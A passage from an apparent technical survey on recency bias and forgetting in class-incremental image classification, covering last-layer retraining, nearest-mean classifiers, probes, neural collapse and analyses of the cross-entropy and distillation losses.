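and the old class has the opposite score. If photographs differ from generated images more than the two classes differ from each other, the new class wins, although both weight vectors have length one. The argument depends on generated images and does not carry over to replay of real ones.

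Hou and colleagues describe two other problems that can't be found by comparing norms. The weight vectors of new classes can point in nearly the same direction as those of old classes, which makes the classes hard to tell apart. The old classes' weight vectors can also stop fitting the features as well as they once did.

### Retraining the last layer on all the data

Measuring weights doesn't show how many errors they cause. Wu and colleagues tested their effect in a 2019 experiment on CIFAR-100 that used exemplars and distillation. After each of the five tasks, they froze the features and retrained only the last layer, using all the training images from every class learned so far. The table shows the accuracy over those classes after each task.

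| Classes learned | Original last layer | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85.1% | 84.4% |
| 40 | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| 60 | 59.4% | 69.5% |
| 80 | 50.4% | 64.0% |
| 100 | 40.3% | 60.9% |

Retraining brought no benefit after the first task, when there were no old classes, but the gain grew with every later task and reached 20.6 points at the end. The strong preference for the last 20 classes also largely disappeared from the confusion matrix. The features had been trained on all the tasks in sequence, so sequential learning had not made a strong preference for new classes unavoidable.

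Retraining did not make the network as accurate as one trained on all 100 classes together. Wu and colleagues show this in a graph, and Zhao and colleagues report 70.1% for joint training with the same kind of network. Based on these figures, an ideal last layer would close about 21 of the 30 points between 40.3% and 70.1%, and the other 9 would require better features.

Some of the 21 points may come from better separation among the old classes, because the retrained layer saw 500 images of each old class, while the original layer had about 25 in the last session. BiC, the paper's correction method, adjusts the logits of all new classes with two shared numbers and leaves the old classes in the same order relative to one another. It reached 56.7%, which is 16 of the 21 points, so most of the gain from retraining came from the balance between old and new classes.

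The 9 points are harder to interpret, because a difference in accuracy doesn't show whether the errors favour new classes. Wu and colleagues attribute the 9 points to bias within the feature layers, but lost distinctions between old classes or inter-task confusion could also produce the difference.

The experiment is useful for diagnosis, but a learner could not use it as a method, because retraining in the last session required 40,000 images of old classes and the learner's memory held 2,000.

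### Replacing the last layer with class means

Łapacz and colleagues trained the network with its usual last layer but replaced that layer for prediction with a nearest-mean classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average features are closest. This classifier has no weight vectors or bias terms that could grow during training. Both classifiers use the same network at the same point in training, so the features can't explain a difference between their predictions.

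They calculated the class means in two ways. The first took old-class means from the stored exemplars, so a learner could use this method in practice. The second, called the oracle, used all training images seen so far. The table gives the final accuracy with a memory of 2,000 exemplars.

| Image set | Ordinary last layer | Means from exemplars | Means from all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 25.5% | 35.2% | 38.8% |
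| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 21.0% | 31.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes, 5 tasks | 40.5% | 52.2% | 57.4% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes, 10 tasks | 32.4% | 45.0% | 51.2% |

The oracle gained 13 to 19 points over the ordinary last layer. The version with exemplars achieved about two thirds or more of that gain in every row, using only images the learner had kept. These exemplars therefore held much of the information needed for better predictions, but training the ordinary last layer on them had not made good use of it.

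With class means, the task confusion matrix was much closer to diagonal, and the share of old images assigned to the latest task stayed low throughout the sequence. Class means also removed the slight preference for the final task that remained under joint incremental training. Average accuracy under joint training was similar with both classifiers, so the preference had little effect on it.

Łapacz and colleagues mainly studied the stability gap, a sharp fall in accuracy on old tasks early in each new task, followed by a partial recovery. For ten tasks on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 63% of its earlier value with the ordinary last layer and by 23% with the oracle. The features therefore remained fairly usable even when the network's predictions were at their worst. To test whether the untrained weights of new classes cause the fall, the researchers froze the features at the start of each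 task and trained only the last layer for a few passes through the data before training the whole network, but they saw no benefit.

The nearest-mean classifier was also more accurate when both classifiers were given the task each image came from. Recency bias does not affect that comparison, so some of the gain in the table must come from choosing better among the classes within a task.

### Shallow and deep forgetting

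Retraining a last layer on frozen features is an example of a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's features to find out what those features distinguish. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, use probes to divide forgetting into two kinds. Let $A_{ij}$ be the network's own accuracy on task $j$ after it has learned task $i$, and let $A^\star_{ij}$ be the accuracy of a probe at the same point. Then

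$$F^{\text{shallow}}_{i\to j} = A_{jj} - A_{ij}, \qquad F^{\text{deep}}_{i\to j} = A^\star_{jj} - A^\star_{ij}.$$

Shallow forgetting is the fall in the network's own accuracy, and deep forgetting is the fall in the probe's. If the network's accuracy on the first task drops from 80% to 30% while the probe's drops from 82% to 75%, shallow forgetting is 50 points and deep forgetting is 7. The features still contain most of the information needed to recognise the first task's classes, but the last layer now often maps them to the wrong classes.

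Lanzillotta and colleagues divided each of three image sets into ten tasks. They trained 18-layer ResNets from scratch on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They also used networks pretrained on ImageNet, with a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and a 50-layer ResNet on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds, shuffling the classes each time. They used experience replay throughout and varied the share of each task's images that the learner stored.

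Small stores of old images prevented most deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting fell much more slowly as the store grew. The difference between the two disappeared only when the learner kept nearly all the old images. Networks pretrained on ImageNet showed hardly any deep forgetting, even with very few stored images. The difference also appeared with DER and iCaRL on CIFAR-100, so it is not specific to plain replay.

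In another experiment, Lanzillotta and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into four tasks of 25 classes, stored 5% of the old images (25 per class), and reduced the features to ten numbers. Shallow forgetting was 52 points and deep forgetting was 26. When the network was given the task of each image and had a separate last layer for each task, the figures were 18 and 15. The last layer therefore added 26 points of forgetting to the loss in the features when classes from different tasks had to compete, but only 3 when they did not. Deep forgetting of 26 points is still considerable, perhaps because ten numbers leave little room for 100 classes.

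### Neural collapse and minority collapse

Lanzillotta and colleagues explain the difference with a regularity called neural collapse. It appears when a network continues to train after it already classifies all its training images correctly, and it has three parts:

- The features of all training images in a class converge on the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out as evenly as possible. With $K$ classes, the cosine between any two of them is $-1/(K-1)$, so three classes form the corners of an equilateral triangle.
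- Each class's weight vector in the last layer points in the direction of its class mean.

The pattern changes when some classes have far fewer training examples than others. Below a certain threshold, the features of the rare classes shrink towards the centre and their weight vectors become nearly identical, an effect called minority collapse. In class-incremental learning, the old classes are the minority, and without replay they are absent. The last layer then cannot separate them, and new classes dominate its scores.

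Minority collapse is a plausible cause of recency bias when new images greatly outnumber exemplars. But it can't explain the results of Lanzillotta and colleagues, because they drew the same number of images from every task for each training step. With this balanced replay, the old classes kept their place in the even arrangement, yet shallow forgetting remained large.

They attribute the remaining loss to how badly a few exemplars represent a class. The network trains on the same stored images repeatedly, and their features cluster especially tightly around their mean. The features of old images that the learner didn't store vary in many more directions. Since the exemplars hardly vary in those directions, what the last layer does there doesn't affect the training loss. Many different last layers therefore classify all exemplars correctly, but most of them misplace the boundaries between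 classes for other images.

A simple case shows how a narrow spread of exemplars can favour new classes. Suppose the features are a single number. Images of an old class have values between −2 and 2, images of a new class have values between 3 and 5, and the stored exemplars of the old class lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Any boundary between 0.1 and 3 classifies the training images perfectly. If training puts it halfway, at 1.55, the network assigns old images with values between 1.55 and 2 to the new class, but assigns no new images to the old class. If all the old images were available, the boundary would lie between 2 and 3 and there would be no errors. Wu and colleagues proposed in 2019 that this narrow spread biases a network towards new classes.

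To test their explanation, Lanzillotta and colleagues built classifiers for Tiny-ImageNet directly from feature statistics, using the mean of each class and the average spread around those means. They then replaced the true statistics with estimates from the exemplars. The estimated means lay too far from the centre, and using them lowered accuracy. Ignoring the spread lowered it sharply. A classifier that estimated both the means and the spread from the exemplars was less accurate than the network's last layer.

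They also found that the random initial weight vectors of new classes are much shorter than the trained vectors of old classes, although other researchers find that the new vectors are longer by the end of training. When they gave the new vectors the same initial length as the old ones, the features stopped growing in scale from task to task, but accuracy and forgetting barely changed.

A mathematical part of the paper examines how well old classes remain separable after long training. It uses the signal-to-noise ratio between two classes,

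$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2)},$$

which compares the squared distance between the class means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ with the total spread within the classes, given by their covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$. Without replay, old classes come to resemble classes the network has never seen. What still separates them lies in directions that the new classes do not use, and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, gradually erases it. The class means in those directions shrink by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ per training step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. With the values used for CIFAR-100, 0.1 and 0.0001, they would need about 69,000 steps to halve, and one task takes about 15,600. This helps explain why probes still find old classes in networks trained without replay.

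With any replay, the ratio approaches a nonzero level proportional to $r^2 = \pi^2/(1-\pi)^2$. Here $\pi$ is the share of an old class's features that behaves like those of a fully trained class, and it rises with the number of exemplars. The guarantee is weak for small stores, since $r^2$ is 1 when $\pi$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $\pi$ is 0.1. The evidence that a small store keeps the classes usefully separate therefore comes more from the experiments than from the theorem. The theory also covers only the end of long training, not the early steps of a new task, when Łapacz and colleagues saw the steepest losses.

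The main limitation of shallow forgetting as a measure of recency bias is that it only measures accuracy, so it also includes old images assigned to other old classes and errors that arise simply because there are more classes to choose from. Confusion matrices from Wu and colleagues and from Łapacz and colleagues provide the evidence that a faulty last layer sends images specifically to the newest classes.

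### What the features lose or never gain

Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, applied the retraining test to a range of methods. They trained 18-layer ResNets first on 500 ImageNet classes, then on five tasks of 100 new classes each, with 20 exemplars per old class. Using the features from each stage, they trained a new last layer on the complete training data for all 1,000 classes.

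The table compares each network's own final accuracy with its accuracy after retraining. Hou and colleagues' method, LUCIR, ignores the length of the weight vectors. POD and AFC limit how much the features inside the network can change. The expandable network adds a new set of feature layers for every task and freezes the earlier ones.

| Method | Own classifier, final | Retrained, features after 500 classes | Retrained, features after 1,000 classes |
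|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with exemplars | 31.5% | 60.4% | 52.2% |
| iCaRL | 17.2% | 61.8% | 53.9% |
| LUCIR | 41.0% | 62.1% | 62.8% |
| POD | 58.6% | 62.9% | 62.6% |
| AFC | 59.0% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| Expandable network | 63.8% | 60.0% | 66.9% |
| Joint training | 70.8% | 60.4% | 70.8% |

How much of the accuracy loss comes from the last layer depends on the method. For fine-tuning, the last layer and the features contributed about equally. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy by 20.7 points, to 52.2%, but joint training was another 18.6 points better. The features were also worse than they had been after the first 500 classes. For AFC, retraining added only 3.9 points, and the remaining gap to joint training was twice as large.

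In LUCIR, every class's weight vector has the same length, so length can't bias predictions toward any class. Retraining the last layer still raised accuracy by 21.8 points, about as much as it did for fine-tuning. This confirms that a last layer can fit its features badly even when its weight vectors are equal in length, though the figures don't show whether the errors went to new classes.

LUCIR, POD and AFC preserved their features but hardly improved them. With a retrained last layer, features from the final stage scored within a point of those from the first. Kim and Han also compared the features using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two networks treat the same images as similar. By this measure, every layer under AFC remained highly similar between the first and last stages. Under fine-tuning, the early layers changed little and the later ones changed a great deal.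 Kim and Han also tested a network whose features were entirely frozen after the first 500 classes. It reached 60.5%, more than any method in the table except the expandable network and joint training.

Stable features of this kind are not biased towards new classes and may even put them at a disadvantage, because the network never learns features suited to them. The large first task probably contributes to this stability, since features learned from 500 classes are already useful for many others, which leaves less to learn later. Kim and Han accept that this may explain part of the result, but point out that joint training still improved the features by more than ten points.

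Fine-tuning did show an effect of recency in the features. Even with a new last layer trained equally on all classes, the network was most accurate on each group of classes just after learning it, and its accuracy on that group fell as later groups arrived. The newest classes thus benefited from features that suited them, in addition to any advantage in the last layer.

*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) distinguishes features that have moved from features that have lost information. It trained networks on two tasks in succession and applied probes trained at the end of the first task to the features after the second. Accuracy fell most for plain training and elastic weight consolidation. It then used a linear transformation to map the features back towards their old positions, which restored most of the accuracy. Recovery was incomplete for every method except Learning without Forgetting. Most of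 the apparent loss was therefore a shift that a linear transformation could reverse, but some information was lost.

The last layer and the features may also affect each other. Zhao and colleagues forced all of the last layer's weight vectors to have length one throughout training, and final accuracy rose only from 42.9% to 46.0%. They suggest that when the last layer can't adapt to the new data, the features adapt more and become more biased, but they did not measure the features to test this.

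### How far to trust a probe

A high probe accuracy doesn't prove that the network has remembered a class, because features learned from other classes can be enough to recognise it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of how to remove information from trained networks, includes a network trained on CIFAR-10 without any aeroplanes. A probe trained on that network's features, using labelled images that included aeroplanes, still recognised 45.1% of aeroplanes. Similarly, Kim and Han found that features learned from the first 500 classes supported an accuracy of over 60% on all 1,000, including the 500 that the network had not yet been trained on.

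Comparing probes over time reduces this problem. According to *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026), early work found very little forgetting in the features, which led several groups to concentrate on the last layer. A later study compared probe accuracy before and after training on a task and did find forgetting in the features. Lanzillotta and colleagues similarly define deep forgetting as the probe accuracy measured just after a task minus the probe accuracy measured later.

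What a probe can show about recency bias also depends on which classes it includes. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), a network's accuracy on its first task fell from 54.8% to zero after it had learned later ones. A new last layer on the same frozen features brought it back to 41.5%. But this layer was trained only on images from the first task and never had to distinguish those classes from later ones, so the result is weak evidence about recency bias. The layers retrained by Wu and colleagues and by Kim and Han provide much better evidence because they had to choose among the classes of all tasks.

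Low probe accuracy on a single network can come from either forgetting or inter-task confusion. To separate the two, Hess and colleagues probe an ensemble of networks designed to retain everything it has learned. If probe accuracy is still lower than with joint training, forgetting can't be the reason.

A successful probe also doesn't show which part of the network changed. Suppose a network has two features, and its last-layer weight vectors are (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for cows. Training on cows leaves these weights unchanged but moves the features of cat images to (1, 2), while cow images have features (0, 4). The cat images now score 1 for cat and 2 for cow, so the network labels them cows. Retraining the last layer can fix this, for example by subtracting 1.5 from every cow score, even though the error arose because the features moved and the original weight vectors were equally long.

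*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes how training can move the features in this way. When all classes share one last layer, the correct output for every old class on a new image is zero. Training can bring these outputs closer to zero by changing the old classes' weight vectors or by moving the features away from those vectors. Images of old classes that share features with the new images then get a lower output for their correct class. A probe can recover these classes if the features still separate them, even though part of the damage occurred before the last layer.

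## Why training produces the bias: analyses of the loss

Training changes a network's weights only through the gradient of the loss. We can therefore start explaining why the last layer comes to favour new classes by looking at the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to each class's logit.

### How cross-entropy moves the logits

For an image of class $y$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

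Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning*, call the first term positive supervision, because reducing it raises the logit of the correct class. The second term is negative supervision, because reducing it pushes logits down. The derivative with respect to the logit of any class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y],$$

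where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. In words, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the target.

Each gradient descent step raises the correct class's logit in proportion to $1-p_y$ and lowers every other class's logit in proportion to the probability the model assigns to that class. Softmax probabilities are always above zero, so a class with no images in the batch always has its logit lowered, though by less as its probability shrinks.

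The network can't set logits directly, so it changes the last layer's weight vectors. The gradient for $w_k$ is the same number multiplied by the image's features, $(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y])\,\phi(x)$. A step on image $x$ with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the logit of class $k$ on a different image $x'$ by

$$-\eta\,(p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=y])\;\phi(x)^\top\phi(x').$$

In most image networks the features are never negative, so the product $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ can't be negative either. Training on photographs of cows therefore lowers the cat score on photographs of cats as well, by an amount that depends on how many features the cow and cat photographs share.

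Suppose a network has learned cats and now sees its first cow. A cat photograph has features (2, 1) and the cow photograph has features (1, 2). The weight vectors are (1, 0) for cat and (0, 0) for cow, so the cat photograph scores 2 for cat and 0 for cow. The cow photograph has logits of 1 for cat and 0 for cow, which give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. One step on the cow photograph with a learning rate of 0.5 subtracts 0.5 × 0.73 × (1, 2), or about (0.37, 0.73), from the cat weights and adds the same amount to the cow weights. The cat photograph now scores 0.54 for cat and 1.46 for cow, so the network misclassifies it as a cow after a single update that included no cats.

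Replay adds upward pushes on the old classes' logits, which can balance the downward ones. If $n_k$ of the $N$ training images belong to class $k$, the average gradient for the last layer's constant $b_k$ is the average of the predicted probability $p_k$ over all training images, minus $n_k/N$. Training therefore stops changing $b_k$ when the network's average probability for the class equals the class's share of the training images. An old class with only a few exemplars reaches this balance at a low average probability. If it has no exemplars, its share is zero, and no finite logit satisfies the condition.

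### The class-frequency account

He, Wang and Chen (2021), in *A Tale of Two CILs*, use Bayes' theorem to calculate how large the resulting shift should be. Let $\pi_c$ be the share of class $c$ in the training data and $p(x\mid c)$ the probability of image $x$ among images of that class. If the network has learned the true class probabilities of its training data, then

$$p_{\text{train}}(c\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid c)\,\pi_c}{\sum_j p(x\mid j)\,\pi_j}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z_c = \log p(x\mid c) + \log \pi_c + a(x).$$

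The term $a(x)$ is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. Each logit thus contains the logarithm of the class's training frequency. If the classes have different shares $\pi_c^{\text{test}}$ at test time, the correct logit is

$$z_c + \log\frac{\pi_c^{\text{test}}}{\pi_c}.$$

Wu and colleagues described the imbalance between old and new classes in 2019. In the last of ten tasks in the usual CIFAR-100 protocol, the network trains on 5,000 new images, 500 for each of ten classes, and on 2,000 exemplars, about 22 for each of 90 old classes. Each new class makes up 7.1% of the training data and each old class 0.32%, but every class makes up 1% of the test set. The logit of a new class is therefore too high by $\ln(7.1/1) \approx 2.0$, and that of an old class too low by $\ln(1/0.32) \approx 1.1$. Together, these errors favor a new class over an old one by $\ln 22.5 \approx 3.1$.

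With this shift, the network assigns an image to an old class only if the image is more than 22.5 times as probable under that class as under any new one. If the image is ten times as probable under the correct old class, the network still gives the new class more than twice the probability of the old one. This is appropriate for the training data, where 71% of the images belong to new classes and an ambiguous image probably does too, but it causes errors when the test set contains all classes equally.

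All ten new classes have the same number of images, so they all receive the same shift. When the same number is added to the logits of every class in a task, it is called a task-level offset. It can change how those classes rank against classes from other tasks, but not how they rank against each other.

On this account, the bias should grow over the sequence when the memory is fixed, because each old class keeps fewer exemplars as classes accumulate. The offset should rise from $\ln 2.5 \approx 0.9$ in the second task to $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ in the fifth and 3.1 in the tenth. This fits the measurements by Łapacz and colleagues, whose index of bias toward the latest task rose over the sequence. The offset depends on how often a class enters the training batches, not on how many of its images the memory holds. In experience replay, where each new class appears nine times as often as each old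 one in the tenth task, the offset for that task falls to $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$.

He and colleagues name three assumptions that may fail:

- The number of images may be a poor measure of a class's weight in training. Twenty photographs of one cat tell the network less than twenty photographs of different cats.
- The network must have converged. After too few passes through the data, its outputs do not yet reflect the class frequencies.
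- Training and test images of a class must come from the same distribution. A handful of exemplars may not represent it.

A further difficulty with convergence is that a large network can memorize its exemplars and give every training image a probability near one for the correct class. Its average probabilities then match the class frequencies automatically, regardless of what it predicts for unseen images. In that case, the equations no longer determine the offset on test images, and 3.1 is better read as a guide to the size of the effect than as a prediction for a particular network. The network also inherits weights from earlier sessions, in which the old classes had 500 images each, and a short session may not erase the effect of that training.

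Equal class frequencies also don't remove all forgetting. Lanzillotta and colleagues used balanced replay, which should make the offset zero, yet shallow forgetting remained large. Shallow forgetting also includes errors other than recency bias, so this result limits the frequency account but doesn't refute it.

### Why distillation leaves the offset in place

The distillation loss of Learning without Forgetting does not change if all old logits fall together, and its gradient shows what this means during training. With $q'_k$ and $p'_k$ for the softened probabilities that the old and new networks give the old classes, the gradient is

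$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}}{\partial z_k} = \frac{p'_k - q'_k}{T}\ \text{ for an old class,}\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}}{\partial z_k} = 0\ \text{ for a new class.}$$

The old and new models' probabilities over the old classes each add up to one, so the distillation gradients over the old-class logits add up to zero. Distillation can therefore raise the logit of one old class, such as cat, only by lowering the logits of other old classes. It does not push their average up or down, whereas cross-entropy on new images pushes that average down.

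Zhao and colleagues make the same point by comparing how the loss penalizes different errors. Suppose the old network gives a cat photograph logits of 3 for cat and 1 for dog. If the new network gives 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 5 for cow, it labels the photograph a cow, but the distillation loss at temperature 2 is 0.58, the lowest value it can have. If the new network gives 1 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for cow, it labels the photograph a dog, and the loss rises to 1.04. When the network has to misclassify some old images, the loss is therefore lower if it assigns them to new classes than to other old ones. Zhao and colleagues add that the biased network becomes the teacher in the next session, so the error can accumulate.

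Gao, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Maintaining Fairness in Logit-based Knowledge Distillation for Class-Incremental Learning* that distillation also contributes to recency bias by requiring too exact a match with the old network's logits. They trained a network with Learning without Forgetting on CIFAR-100, split into five tasks, and measured accuracy at every update. When the second task began, accuracy on the first fell from about 80% to about 40% and then partly recovered. At the start of a task, the new network is still a copy of the old one, so $p'_k = q'_k$, the distillation gradient is almost zero, and the penalty resists change only after the outputs have moved.

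They then included the new classes in the new network's distillation softmax, so that raising the new logits lowers the probabilities of the old classes and increases the penalty. The network recovered almost all its accuracy on the first task, but its accuracy on the second stayed at zero. It assigned images of the new classes to old classes in nearly the same pattern as its teacher, which had not been trained on the new classes.

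The reason is that the teacher's probabilities over the old classes add up to one. To match them exactly, the new network must give the new classes a probability of zero, even on their own images. Cross-entropy, however, is lowest when the correct new class has a probability of one on those images. The result depends on the weights of the two losses. At temperature 1 and with equal weights, the network minimizes the total loss by giving the correct new class a probability of one half and dividing the other half among the old classes in the teacher's proportions, so it would still predict the new class. If distillation has twice the weight, the new class receives one third, and the network predicts an old class whenever the teacher gave that class more than 50%. Gao and colleagues found that the teacher gave an old class more than 50% on 78.4% of the new images, and more than 90% on 35.6%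 of them.

This experiment demonstrates the conflict, but it produced a bias toward old classes, so it is weak evidence that exact matching causes recency bias. It does show that a penalty strong enough to keep the old logits high can stop the network from learning the new classes at all.

Gao and colleagues standardise each network's logits before comparing them, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The new network can then change the level and spread of its logits as long as it keeps their relative pattern. They illustrate this with two invented students. The first stays close to the teacher's logits and has a distillation loss of 0.014 and a cross-entropy of 0.668. The second keeps only the pattern and has a distillation loss of 0.131 and a cross-entropy of 0.313. Ordinary distillation favours the first student, although the second learns the new class better.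 After standardisation, the second student's distillation loss is close to zero.

In Gao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, standardisation helped most when the learner kept exemplars. It raised the final accuracy of a replay baseline from 48.5% to 52.7% after five tasks and from 43.8% to 46.8% after ten. For Learning without Forgetting, which keeps no exemplars, accuracy rose from 37.6% to 38.7% after five tasks but fell from 21.7% to 19.6% after ten. A second loss, which compares how each old class's score varies from image to image, raised these two results to 46.1% and 22.8%. That loss was designed for fairness among the old classes, so the larger gain without exemplars did not come from the part of the method that addresses bias between old and new classes.

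### Old classes with equal counts but different ages

Under the frequency account, two old classes with the same number of exemplars should have the same offset. Ma and Zhu tested this by comparing old classes from different tasks. They propose that the timing of a class's examples matters as well as their number, and they measure it with a quantity called temporal positive supervision strength.

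Suppose the network sees one image per step, starting at step 0. For class $k$, let $a_k[n]$ be $+1$ if the image at step $n$ belongs to the class and $-1$ if it does not. After $N$ steps, the supervision strength is

$$Q_k[N] = \lambda\,a_k[N-1] + \lambda^2 a_k[N-2] + \dots + \lambda^N a_k[0], \qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

Recent images therefore count for more than earlier ones, and $\lambda$ sets how slowly an image's weight fades. With four steps and $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights are 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. A class whose only image comes at the first step has $Q = 0.0625 - 0.125 - 0.25 - 0.5 = -0.81$. A class whose only image comes at the last step has $Q = 0.06$.

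Their theorem generalises the example. Let $S_k[n]$ be the number of images of class $k$ up to step $n$. If classes A and B have the same total, and A is never behind B in the running count, then $Q_A[N] \le Q_B[N]$. The proof rearranges the sum into

$$Q_A[N]-Q_B[N] = -2\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\big(\lambda^{N-1-n}-\lambda^{N-n}\big)\big(S_A[n]-S_B[n]\big).$$

Both brackets are zero or more, the first because $\lambda$ is below 1 and the second because A is ahead or level throughout. The difference is therefore zero or less.

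Ma and Zhu trained a network with experience replay and plotted the precision and recall of each old class against its $Q$ at the end of training. The old classes all had the same number of exemplars in the last session. Classes from earlier tasks had lower $Q$, higher precision and lower recall. Several other replay methods showed the same pattern. On 100 ImageNet classes, recall was lower for earlier classes even in networks that used weight alignment. This correction shortens all new weight vectors by one common factor, so it cannot change the order among old classes.

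High precision with low recall suggests that a class's scores are too low, not that its features have been lost, as in the worked example of a confusion matrix. The bias thus appears to vary gradually with the age of a class, rather than only separating the newest task from all earlier ones.

The explanation in terms of $Q$ is less certain than the observation. The theorem orders the values of $Q$ but does not apply to logits. $Q$ also counts every image of another class as a push of $-1$, whereas in the actual gradient the push is proportional to $p_k$ and fades once a class has a low score.

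Ma and Zhu obtained the best accuracy in their search with $\lambda = 0.995$, which halves an image's influence about every 138 updates. A last session with 7,000 images in batches of 128 has about 55 updates per pass, so after 50 passes the influence of training before that session has fallen by a factor of about one million. Two old classes with equal numbers of exemplars would then have almost the same $Q$, so $Q$ would not explain the difference in their recall. Ma and Zhu acknowledge that an exponential may not capture how long learned features persist. A class's age is also correlated with other factors, such as the number of sessions in which the features could drift, and a correlation with $Q$ can't separate their effects.

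The proposed effect depends on repeated training against the old classes. Ma and Zhu note that it does not arise in methods that freeze a pre-trained network, keep no exemplars and leave old classes out of the loss. For other methods, they propose a Temporal-Adjusted Loss, which weakens the downward push on classes with a low $Q$.

### Old classes with equal counts and equal ages

A class's age does not explain all the differences in accuracy either. *Defying Imbalanced Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning* (2024) reported that, under replay, classes from the same old task can start with similar accuracy and end up with very different accuracy. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, measured how common and how large these differences are.

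The study sampled 1,200 training sessions on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, varying the class order and the number of new classes. The learner stored 8%, 20% or 40% of the images of every old class. The study defined the forgetting of a class as the drop from its accuracy when new, divided by that accuracy, so 0 means no loss and 1 means complete loss.

In the second session, all old classes come from the first task and have the same age and number of exemplars. Even so, forgetting was higher in the worst-affected class than in the least-affected one, by an average of 0.59 on CIFAR-100 and 0.70 on Tiny-ImageNet. The gap between the more-forgotten half of the classes and the other half was 0.25 on CIFAR-100 and 0.28 on Tiny-ImageNet. Neither class frequency nor task order can explain these gaps.

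To look for a cause, Tamajo and colleagues derived three measures of interference from the gradients of the last layer. Each measures how strongly some part of the training step opposes the direction that would reduce the loss on all the original images of a class:

- New-class interference comes from the new images' push on the old class's own weights. This is the downward push that cross-entropy gives to absent classes.
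- Self-induced interference comes from the gap between the gradient on the class's exemplars and the gradient on its full set of images.
- Cross-class interference comes from the same gap in all the other old classes.

Of the three measures, self-induced interference best predicted how classes ranked by forgetting, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and 0.56 to 0.68 on Tiny-ImageNet. New-class interference had correlations of 0.65 to 0.75 on CIFAR-100 and 0.46 to 0.53 on Tiny-ImageNet, but most of this correlation disappeared after controlling for the other two measures. Cross-class interference was the weakest predictor, with correlations of no more than 0.40. A linear combination of all three reached 0.88 to 0.91 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 to 0.77 on Tiny-ImageNet.

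The strongest correlation is partly built into the measure. Once the network fits a class's exemplars, their gradient is close to zero, so the gap is roughly the gradient on the full set with its sign reversed. Self-induced interference is then roughly the size of that gradient, which is large when the network misclassifies the class's other images. The measure therefore partly reflects forgetting that is already happening. However, Tamajo and colleagues found that values from early in a session predicted the final ranking almost as well as values from the whole session.

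They also repeated selected sessions with different new classes but the same exemplars, random seed and starting weights. An old class tended to have more self-induced interference in the runs where the new classes pushed harder against it, with average correlations from 0.40 to 0.76. This is better evidence of a cause, since only the new classes changed. It suggests that how much interference an old class has depends on which new classes arrive, probably because some old and new classes resemble each other more than others.

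An earlier proposal, *Defying Imbalanced Forgetting*, used resemblance alone, measured as the average logit the network gives an old class on new images before the session starts. Tamajo and colleagues found that this measure correlated moderately with forgetting in the second session, but the correlation averaged only 0.25 in the third session on Tiny-ImageNet.

These results report accuracy but not which classes the model predicts when it is wrong, so they don't measure recency bias directly. They do limit what a task-level offset can explain, because one number per task can't produce large differences between classes in the same task.

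### Choosing the task and choosing the class

The division between what an offset can and can't affect has an exact form. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split the probability of class $j$ in task $k$ into two factors:

$$P(\text{class } j \text{ of task } k\mid x) = P(\text{class } j\mid \text{task } k, x)\;P(\text{task } k\mid x).$$

A network with a single softmax makes both choices implicitly. The probability of a task is the sum of the probabilities of its classes, and the choice within the task is each class's share of that sum. Suppose a cat photograph receives probabilities of 0.20 for cat, 0.05 for dog, 0.60 for cow and 0.15 for horse. The task of cats and dogs then has a probability of 0.25, and within it cat has 0.80. The cross-entropy splits accordingly:

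$$-\ln 0.20 = -\ln 0.25 - \ln 0.80, \qquad 1.61 = 1.39 + 0.22.$$

Most of the loss comes from predicting the wrong task. If we lower both new logits by 2, the probability of the correct task rises to 0.71 and that of cat rises to 0.57, while the probability of cat given its task stays at 0.80. A task-level offset therefore changes the probability of each task but not the relative probabilities of the classes within it.

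Kim and colleagues use this split to prove that if the loss for choosing the task is at most $\delta$ and the loss for choosing the class within it is at most $\epsilon$, the total loss is at most $\epsilon+\delta$. Conversely, if the total loss is at most $\eta$, each part is also at most $\eta$. Doing well on both choices is therefore necessary and sufficient for a low total loss, whether or not a method makes them separately.

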